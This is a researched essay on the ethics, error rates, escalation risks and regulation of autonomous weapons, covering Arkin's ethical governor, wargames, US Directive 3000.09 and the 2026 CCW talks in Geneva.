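Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could behave more ethically in war than human soldiers. He starts with how badly soldiers behave. In a 2006 survey by the US Army's medical service, fewer than half of the American soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

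Arkin attributes many such abuses, and many honest mistakes, to fear, anger, revenge and exhaustion, none of which affect a robot. A robot also has no life to protect, so it can wait for someone who may not be a threat to shoot first, when a soldier might fire to be safe. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit what they see to what they expect, and cites the crew of the USS *Vincennes*. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them.

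He doesn't claim that such a machine exists. He would use it alongside soldiers in narrow roles, and he has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can at least match the conduct of real soldiers, which is an easier standard to meet than perfection. Kramer mentions a related argument that weapons should be required to carry AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit.

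Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, replied that robots can't apply the rules. Their sensors and software can't reliably recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering, or tell fighters from civilians, especially when the fighters don't wear uniforms. He also pointed out that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian. The law mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants, and leaves soldiers to apply that with common sense. Robots lack the common sense and the grasp of a situation that a soldier uses to work out why a person is running or carrying a gun.

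The two disagree mostly about perception. Arkin's governor could follow its rules perfectly and still permit a massacre, because it would rely on the recognition software's labels. If the software labels a farmer with a spade as a rifleman, the governor's rules won't prevent the shooting. A machine's calm doesn't correct such an error. In Kabul, too, the people who killed Zemari Ahmadi's family had the facts wrong, and the inquiry didn't find that they had acted out of anger.

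Lack of emotion can also remove a restraint. Human Rights Watch has argued that compassion stops some soldiers from killing civilians even when ordered to. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes. They had no rule about what the colours meant, but they knew who was likely to be wearing them.

Sharkey's objection is much weaker for targets such as Harpy's radars, which can't surrender and rarely look like anything civilian. It is also weaker at sea or in a desert where only military vehicles are moving. Better sensors and recognition software may increase the number of such places. But the V2U and the Molniya are poor support for Arkin. Nobody has reported finding anything like an ethical governor in the wrecks, only software that recognises types of object, which in Zaporizhzhia reportedly included propane tanks. Such software would not stop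 an army from programming a robot to attack a petrol station.

Some opponents would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted in the AI Incident Database, calls the capacity to select targets autonomously "a moral line". But error rates do matter a great deal to the dispute between Arkin and Sharkey.

### Error rates

No public source gives a field error rate for any of these newer weapons. Calculating one would require knowing how many targets the software chose without a person and how many of those were wrong. Beskrestnov's figure of 30 to 50 V2Us a day and the total of 10,000 Hornets cover only launches, not what the drones attacked or who chose the targets. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has said that AI "can make mistakes", according to The Kyiv Independent, but he gave no figure. If a drone has no link, even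 the unit that launched it may not find out what it hit.

A laboratory score alone wouldn't show what share of attacks would be mistaken, because that also depends on the mix of civilian and military vehicles in the area. In a hypothetical example, a drone's software recognises 90 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. The table shows the results if the software examined 10,000 trucks and a drone attacked each one it classed as military.

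| Military share of traffic | Military trucks attacked | Civilian trucks attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,100 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

The software is identical in every row. The drone would make few mistakes on a track near the front that only soldiers use, but on a main road where one truck in twenty is military, just over half of its attacks would be on civilians. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate in both places. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the drone attacks, but it will then miss more of the real targets.

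Arkin's comparison also needs an error rate for people doing the same job, and the inquiries into Kabul and Uruzgan don't supply one.

### One flaw in every copy

Scharre makes an argument that would hold even if Arkin's machine existed. He assumes for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon normally works and that armies can use it lawfully, at least in some places, and then asks how much harm it could do if it failed. His answer depends on how hazardous the task is and how long it takes a person to notice and correct the failure. If a person has to approve each attack, that person can stop the weapon after one mistake, or before any. An unsupervised weapon can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

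A one-way drone can attack only once, which limits the damage any single drone can do. But an army launches many drones with the same software, and Scharre warns that they could all fail in the same way before anyone can intervene.

Suppose that each of 100 drones independently has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. The wave will make one mistake on average and will almost never make ten. Now suppose instead that the drones share a flaw that makes them all attack the wrong targets in certain conditions, such as fresh snow, and that these conditions occur in one wave out of 100. The average is still one mistake per wave, but 99 waves make no mistakes and the other makes 100. Testing could easily miss such a flaw, and a long run of successes would make commanders trust the drones more.

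A less dramatic flaw can also cause more wrongful attacks the longer it goes unnoticed. If Russia launched 40 V2Us a day and a flaw misdirected 2 per cent of them, it would cause eight wrongful attacks in ten days. At about 110 launches a day, the rate at which Ukraine used Hornets, the same flaw would cause 22. Hornet operators who receive video might see the problem on the first day and stop launching. Operators of a late-model V2U get no picture back, so they would have to learn of the problem from another drone or from news reports.

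People share errors too. In Kabul a whole team misread the same car, and in 2003 the American Patriot batteries reinforced one another's mistake. But soldiers differ in what they notice and what they are willing to do, so one may object even if the others don't. Identical copies of a program lack that variety, but engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every drone they haven't yet launched. Retraining thousands of soldiers takes much longer and works less reliably.

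Scharre thinks the risk may be manageable for very simple autonomous weapons used only in limited, controlled settings. Harpy comes close to this, since its crew can predict fairly well which signals it will attack. It is harder to predict how a program trained on thousands of pictures will respond to a scene unlike any of them. Better testing would make failures rarer, but Scharre argues that it can't eliminate them in complex systems. He therefore wants armies to count a human in the loop as a safeguard against failure, and to weigh the loss of that safeguard against any gain in speed or resistance to jamming.

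## Wargames on removing soldiers and removing human decisions

Removing soldiers from danger and removing them from the decision to attack are separate changes, although people often discuss them as one. Teleoperation already keeps a Reaper crew in Nevada out of danger, but the crew still decides what to attack. The Harpy makes both changes, since its crew launches it far from the radar it will destroy and nobody approves the target. Only autonomy removes soldiers from the decision, and it can still leave them in danger.

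| | A person decides on each attack | Software decides on each attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldiers present** | A piloted fighter | A Patriot battery in automatic mode |
| **Soldiers far away** | A Reaper | A Harpy |

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons can replace soldiers in many roles, so a state that starts a war would lose fewer of its soldiers and its leaders would suffer less political harm. Remotely driven robots would have the same effect. Autonomy makes the problem worse mainly by letting a state use more robots, because a state that needs an operator for every robot will run short of operators.

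The loss of a drone or the behaviour of an autonomous weapon has rarely determined the course of a real crisis, so researchers use wargames, in which people make decisions in an invented conflict under set rules. Their main concern is escalation, when a conflict becomes more intense or spreads to new areas.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The cases differ in more than whether the aircraft had a crew, since the jet was a bomber and one of the airmen died. Lin-Greenberg (2022) set up a closer comparison in *Wargame of Drones*.

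Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond to an incident. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

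| Response or concern | Teams that lost a drone (of 4) | Teams that lost a crew (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that had lost a drone joked about it, and one agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator". They still wanted to discourage further attacks, so one proposed fighter escorts for later drone flights and another proposed a show of force near the border. On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off". Even the teams that had lost a crew tried to limit the damage, for instance by choosing targets where a strike would kill few people.

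Seven games is a small sample, but the split on military strikes is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance of randomly assigning the crewed aircraft to those three is 1 in 35. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if 40 per cent of all such teams would recommend a strike over a lost drone, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that none of the four drone teams did so.

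Lin-Greenberg had also expected teams that lost a drone to worry less about America's reputation, but that prediction failed. Three of the four teams did worry about it, but they thought diplomacy and a show of force would be enough.

Every loss of a crewed aircraft in the games involved deaths, so the games couldn't show whether officers were reacting to the deaths or to the attack on a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American officers, which varied whether the aircraft had a pilot and whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

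### Safer to lose, easier to attack

A muted response can encourage the next attack. If Katunia's leaders expect the Americans not to retaliate for a lost drone, they have less reason to avoid shooting one down. Lin-Greenberg reports finding this effect in a separate wargame. In *Game of Drones*, he combines the two effects and argues that drones make clashes between states more frequent but less intense.

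Whether that makes a major conflict less likely depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shootdown leads to airstrikes 30 per cent of the time if the aircraft has a crew and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Ten crewed losses would then lead to three rounds of airstrikes on average. Drones would be safer unless more than 60 were shot down. This assumes the chance stays at 5 per cent, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that it might not. A state that keeps losing drones, especially one with a small fleet, may eventually hit back hard.

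Real cases fit this pattern loosely. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but didn't attack, so killing a crew doesn't always lead to retaliation.

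The same reasoning helps explain a finding in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research institute RAND. After running a wargame, RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. An enemy who attacks soldiers has to expect a strong response from their government, but one who attacks machines may not. Yet RAND also found that an ally might not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment. The ally can see that the force is no smaller, while an enemy cares more about how the other side would respond to an attack.

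### Escalation at machine speed

RAND's game dealt with both autonomy and uncrewed forces. In its scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in the region, and all four had artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, describes the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). Her team had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another while nobody cared. But the fighting escalated until people died, and she says the first deaths made it "a different game". The machines had escalated in ways the players didn't expect and couldn't manage.

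Fast automated replies can escalate a mistake before officers have time to intervene. Suppose two automated forces each answer an attack with one and a half times as many shots, and each takes two seconds to reply. One mistaken shot would lead to a salvo of about 58 shots after ten replies, or 20 seconds. If officers took ten minutes to approve each reply, the same sequence would take 100 minutes, and either side could stop it at any point. Programmers could instead make each reply smaller than the attack so that the exchange died out, but this would work only if both sides measured the attacks in roughly the same way.

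The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings during the conflict to show resolve. A commander who switches to automatic fire gives up some of the ability to back down, which can make a threat more believable. But the enemy has to know about the switch, and the dispute over the SGR-A1 shows that outsiders can't easily tell which mode a weapon is in. An enemy who misses the signal is in more danger without knowing it.

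Burgess Laird, one of Wong's co-authors, sets out further risks in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). These are his arguments rather than results from the game:

- A state that fears a sudden attack by fast autonomous weapons may strike first, so as not to fight with what survives.
- Fighting may move faster than political leaders can talk to each other or look for a way out.
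- Russia might mistake a swarm attack on its air defences in Kaliningrad for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, which depend on some of the same radars and command posts.
- One side may reduce its attacks to signal restraint, and weapons programmed to exploit every opening may treat the lull as a chance to advance.

The Kaliningrad risk depends less on autonomy than the other risks do, because piloted aircraft or cruise missiles could cause the same misunderstanding. Laird notes that Russia already sees American precision weapons this way. The risk of misreading a lull depends much more on autonomy. A designer could program weapons to pause when the enemy pauses, but the enemy could then use a false pause to regroup. People also misread such signals, but they can telephone the other side or consider what its leaders said recently.

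This is also why Lin-Greenberg's results can't reassure anyone about autonomous weapons. His drones were remotely piloted, and the people who chose restraint had half an hour to talk. If software had destroyed the missile site seconds after the Predator went down, their discussion would have come too late. Software doesn't get angry about dead airmen, so a weapon programmed to hold back would do so even after a loss that enraged its owners, unless they changed its orders.

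A weapon can also start a crisis by accident. In 2003 Patriot crews killed allied airmen, whose governments had every reason to accept an apology. If an automated American weapon killed Chinese airmen in the same way during a dispute, China might not believe it was a mistake. RAND notes that past attacks by autonomous systems on friendly or civilian targets may offer lessons about accidents with more advanced ones. Breaking Defense describes a tabletop game by two American research institutions, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, on collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft in the Pacific. The resulting report urged the US government to lead on safety rules.

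### How far to trust the games

RAND called its study exploratory. A wargame can show that a chain of events is possible, but researchers would have to replay the same crisis many times with slower forces to find out whether machine speed caused the escalation. Lin-Greenberg's design is stronger in this respect because the teams faced the same crisis and he changed only the aircraft. But his teams played against a script, so Katunia never reacted to what they did. The players were also all Americans with military experience, while elected leaders would make the real decision and might pay more attention to public anger.

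Lin-Greenberg points out that the low stakes of a wargame may make players more willing to take risks than they would be in reality. Players may also feel less anger about an imaginary crew than about a real one, which would make them less willing to take risks. The low stakes affect every team, but the lack of real anger can only have affected the three teams that lost a crew, so the games may understate how strongly officers would react to real deaths.

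Designers of wargames about future weapons also have to make assumptions about how those weapons will perform. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to add remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. The statistics chosen partly determine how well the vehicles do in the game. Similarly, the results of a game about machine-speed escalation depend on how its designers expect the machines to behave.

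Other specialists disagree about the effects of autonomy. The Forge, an Australian defence website, cites the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, which argued in a report that automated systems are likely to cause escalation. The Forge notes that the report's argument was largely conceptual and lacked real examples. It also cites Jonathan Panter, who warns that serious errors can go unnoticed once machines take over people's work.

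Some newer games use better experimental methods. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games run in early 2023 as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The games varied how much players knew about a rival power's use of AI, so they tested how people react to an opponent's AI, not what autonomous weapons would do.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players take the roles of two nuclear powers in a border dispute. They write that nobody yet knows what causes AI to escalate and that researchers should find out. Games with AI players are easy to repeat, but they can't show how frightened or angry people would behave.

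### Public support for low-risk force

Lin-Greenberg's games begin after a government has sent an aircraft. Governments might also be more willing to send one if it carries no crew. He cites studies by Sarah Kreps and by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, which found that Americans were more likely to support using drones than crewed forces. Other researchers found the same preference among presidents and national security officials.

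A preference for drones doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks. Someone who already supports a strike may just want the safest way to carry it out. If 45 per cent of voters would support an attack by crewed aircraft and 55 per cent would support the same attack by drones, drones would turn a minority into a majority. If the figures were 70 and 80 per cent, a government that follows public opinion would attack in either case, and drones would change only who was at risk.

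Lin-Greenberg also cites research suggesting that people care more about a war's purpose and chance of success than about casualties. If a state can fight with less risk to its soldiers, it might also do so for good ends, such as protecting civilians in a country where it would not have risked its own troops. The effect on public support probably comes mostly from taking soldiers out of danger, because replacing an already safe operator with software does little to reassure voters who worry about casualties.

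The argument also applies mainly to states that can choose whether to fight. Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, and its robots reduce its losses.

### Strawser and Kahn on killing without risk

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft when they can. He reasoned that it is wrong to make a soldier use a dangerous method for a worthwhile task when a safer one works as well. Most people would accept this for bomb disposal, where a robot can spare a technician from approaching the bomb. Strawser's duty applies only if the mission is just and the safer method does not significantly reduce the force's ability to carry it out, which includes distinguishing fighters from civilians.

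The second condition is partly a question of fact. Uruzgan and Kabul show that remote crews can fail badly at distinction, but not whether pilots or soldiers on the spot would have done better. The studies of public support are relevant to a different objection, that protecting soldiers this way tempts governments into unjust wars. If it does, the people killed in those wars have a claim that could outweigh the soldiers' safety. A defender of Strawser can fairly reply that the same reasoning would forbid body armour, but soldiers in body armour still die often enough for voters to notice, while drone crews on another continent almost never die. Lin-Greenberg's wargames somewhat support Strawser, since they suggest that keeping a crew out of danger can also keep a crisis from growing.

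Strawser defended remotely piloted aircraft and opposed autonomous weapons. His principle gives little reason to automate a Reaper's decisions, because its crew is already safe. It gives more reason to automate drones in Ukraine, where Russia hunts operators in shelters near the front. A drone that needed no control link would let them leave as soon as they launched it. But a longer link might protect them just as well without giving up human control, and then the principle wouldn't favour autonomy.

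Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, had raised a deeper objection in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), after NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which no NATO airman died in combat. He asked why soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, many of whom are conscripts who have done nothing wrong. He answered that each side threatens the other, so each may act in self-defence. If one side faces no risk, that justification disappears. Its use of force then looks more like policing, and police may not kill people just for wearing a uniform.

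One reply to Kahn's objection is that self-defence includes defending others. A drone pilot in Nevada may be safe while the infantry the pilot protects are not. Armies have also long used snipers, artillery and submarines against people who couldn't hit back at that moment, and the law of war doesn't require equal danger. The objection is therefore strongest when a state attacks a country where it has no troops to protect, and weakest in Ukraine, where both armies are in constant danger. It applies equally to remotely piloted and autonomous drones, because it depends on who is at risk and not on who chooses the target.

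Wargames can't settle whether the right to kill depends on sharing the risk. Experiments could test Kahn's further prediction that an enemy who can't reach the other side's soldiers will attack its civilians instead. Lin-Greenberg's work suggests that a rival may shoot down more drones, but the rival he studied was a state with missiles and a drone within range. These games didn't include an armed group with neither, which would have fewer choices.

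## American policy and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The United States regulates autonomous weapons through a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite without anyone else's agreement. The directive allows weapons that choose their own targets, though many need approval from senior officials. International rules would probably come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties have discussed the subject in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write rules and left open whether those rules will be binding.

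### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the US directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It aimed to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

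This wording doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander also exercises judgement by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target, even if nobody approves the individual attack. In an August 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and explained that the right level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. There is good reason for this flexibility, because a rule strict enough for an armed robot at a road junction could stop a ship's gun from firing at a missile in time. But it also makes violations hard to prove. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never been clearly defined.

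The directive is more concrete about design and testing:

- Testers must establish that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
- The controls must make clear to a trained operator what the weapon will do by itself, what the operator has to do, and how to switch functions on and off.
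- Lawyers must review the weapon, and operators must learn its limits.

The third requirement might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, whose launchers fired after an officer told them to get ready. The second requirement is harder to meet for a drone that has lost its link, because it can't request input from an operator. It has to detect by itself that it has left the intended area or run out of time, and then break off.

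Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not reducing the risk as far as possible. The directive sets no figure for what is acceptable.

### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces put it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. If the software, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs new approval.

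Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected;
- weapons that operators supervise and that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or mass attacks, provided the targets are equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
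- autonomous weapons that act on equipment by non-lethal and non-physical means.

The table applies these rules to weapons from several countries, as if American forces were acquiring them now.

| Weapon | How the directive would treat it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable | Outside its scope, because an operator guides the munition by hand | No |
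| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous, because the pilot selects the target | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode against missiles | Supervised defence against equipment | No |
| Harpy | Autonomous, because it finds radars that nobody selected individually | Yes |
| Sentry gun with a mode for firing at people without approval | Autonomous, even if its crew normally approves each shot | Yes |

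The last row is relevant to the dispute over South Korea's SGR-A1 gun. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its makers intended it to act as an autonomous weapon. Officials therefore have to review the gun based on what it can do, regardless of its crew's orders. But the rule depends on what the makers intended, so it leaves a gap for a gun that someone could alter later.

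Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of tanks counts, but a model of tank does not, so a drone that attacks any tank of that model would be autonomous. A drone that flies to one oil depot and picks among its storage tanks is harder to classify, because the tanks at a single site could count as a group that the operator selected. On that reading, the Russian Molniya at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station would be semi-autonomous, and its makers would have avoided senior review even though software chose the object to hit.

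The exemption for air defence also depends on what the weapon is meant to attack, so a system meant for missiles stays exempt even if it sometimes mistakes a crewed jet for one, as Patriot did. The testing rules still apply, but the three officials don't have to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of such waivers and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

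### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets but didn't publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV carried. According to the document, current practice is "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and the future will include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document also states that future wars may be so fast, and rivals' AI so advanced, that American forces have to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

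The human is on the loop if the person monitoring can stop an attack, but the quoted words don't make clear whether the person can. An "action" in targeting may also mean something less than an attack, such as sending a drone to look more closely at a building. The remark about completely autonomous systems is much clearer, although it describes a possible need rather than a decision to meet it.

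The doctrine also warns forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's passages on autonomy are about the future. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could abandon the practice without changing the directive.

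The official also didn't say which decisions are critical. The term could refer to approving each attack or to approving the operation as a whole. Patriot's automatic mode can select and fire at targets, so the claim about selecting targets is true only if such software doesn't count as AI.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews. The updated directive must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and follow the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment of AI.

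The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon with a human on the loop would meet that definition. The public text doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force, although it provides for a classified annex.

No revised directive had appeared in public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), which argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Even if it doesn't publish a revision, it must by law tell the congressional defence committees about the change within 30 days.

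A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) warns that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American forces. Such attacks can happen without enemy deception, as when a Patriot missile system killed two British airmen in 2003. But an enemy would also have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing one, because the host country might then withdraw permission to use its bases or airspace. Careful testing therefore serves a military purpose as well as a humanitarian one.

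The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision by operators, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. People wouldn't have to approve each attack, but a weapon such as the later V2Us, which reportedly had no communication link after launch, could hardly meet the supervision requirement.

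The committee also wants a register of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the evidence on error rates missing for today's weapons, at least to officials with access to it. Liang reports that the committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. The Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds the budget of the office that would check the tests. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer of 2026 it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

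### Limits from an AI company and a new command

AI developers can also restrict what armed forces do with their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company insisted that humans make the final decision to use force.

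In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Liang, the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that had never been used against a large American technology company.

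The June memorandum goes further by requiring the Pentagon to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The concern about reliability is reasonable, because soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle. It is a weaker objection to limits that the government and the supplier agree on before anyone uses the system, since commanders can plan around those.

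A large AI company couldn't prevent autonomous weapons by refusing to supply its models, since Russia's V2U drone reportedly relies on freely available software. Restrictions on large models matter more for software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets.

On 30 September Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a new military organisation that a four-star officer will lead. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the Pentagon last created a command of this kind in 2019, for space. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and needs Congress to authorise parts of the plan.

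Despite its name, the command's mission is to build up cheap "unmanned capabilities", which can include machines that people steer the whole time. Creating the command doesn't change the rules on who approves an attack. It will probably increase the number of weapons that need senior review, and its commander will have an interest in getting them approved quickly.

### Bans and restrictions in Geneva

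The CCW consists of a general treaty and separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons mostly want it to ban the most dangerous kinds and restrict the rest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would ban those that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

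Under the ICRC's proposal, Patriot's automatic mode and the anti-radar Harpy would probably remain legal with restrictions, because they attack equipment. A sentry gun that fired at people without approval would be illegal, even behind the fences of the Demilitarized Zone. Drones that attack trucks would be harder to classify, because a moving truck has a driver. Negotiators would have to decide whether a weapon built to recognise the truck also targets the person inside. They would also need a test for "unpredictable" that they could apply to image-recognition software.

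Like the ICRC's proposal, the American directive sets stricter rules for attacks on people than for attacks on equipment. A supervised defensive weapon that targets people loses its exemption from review under the directive, while the ICRC's proposal would make it illegal.

### What happened to the human check

A group of government experts prepared a draft for the November conference. Anews reports that the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible set of rules but not on its legal status.

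An earlier draft required a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. American and Russian delegates had this requirement removed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The article refers to the outlet's late-September report on a Geneva meeting where the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text.

The requirement would have put a human in the loop whenever AI had found the target. Applied literally, it could also have outlawed defences that have to fire before anyone can check, such as a supervised system facing twenty drones at once. But negotiators could have made an exception for defence against missiles and drones. The United States had already written a similar exception into Directive 3000.09, for supervised weapons that attack only equipment. Air defence is therefore a poor reason to drop the human check for attacks on people.

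Russia and Ukraine could both accept a text that calls for human control in general terms but does not require a person to verify targets, although only Ukraine's own rules reportedly include that requirement. Because both could sign it without changing their practice, such a text would not set a permitted level of autonomy.

### The November mandate

The conference lasted five days and ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. Delegates told the experts to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian. The experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have. The options include a binding protocol.

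Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, expects the next two years to help separate weapons that humanitarian law should ban from those that can be permitted under regulation, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

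The mandate does commit states to drafting something, which is more than another round of discussion. The difficulty is the consensus rule, because any of the 128 parties can block both the text and its legal force in 2028 just as they could in 2026. The Guardian says the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing up explosives after a war.)

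Accounts of who blocked a binding mandate differ somewhat. A Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The Guardian puts most of the blame on Russia. Diplomats told the paper that the Russian delegation had deliberately wasted time and negotiated in bad faith, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings that week.

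However, removing Russia's objection might not have produced a treaty. The United States was also unwilling to commit to binding rules. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of The Guardian. The same summary lists Ukraine, China, Iran, and European and NATO countries among those that supported a new protocol or were ready to accept one, so Europe was evidently divided.

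### The case against binding rules

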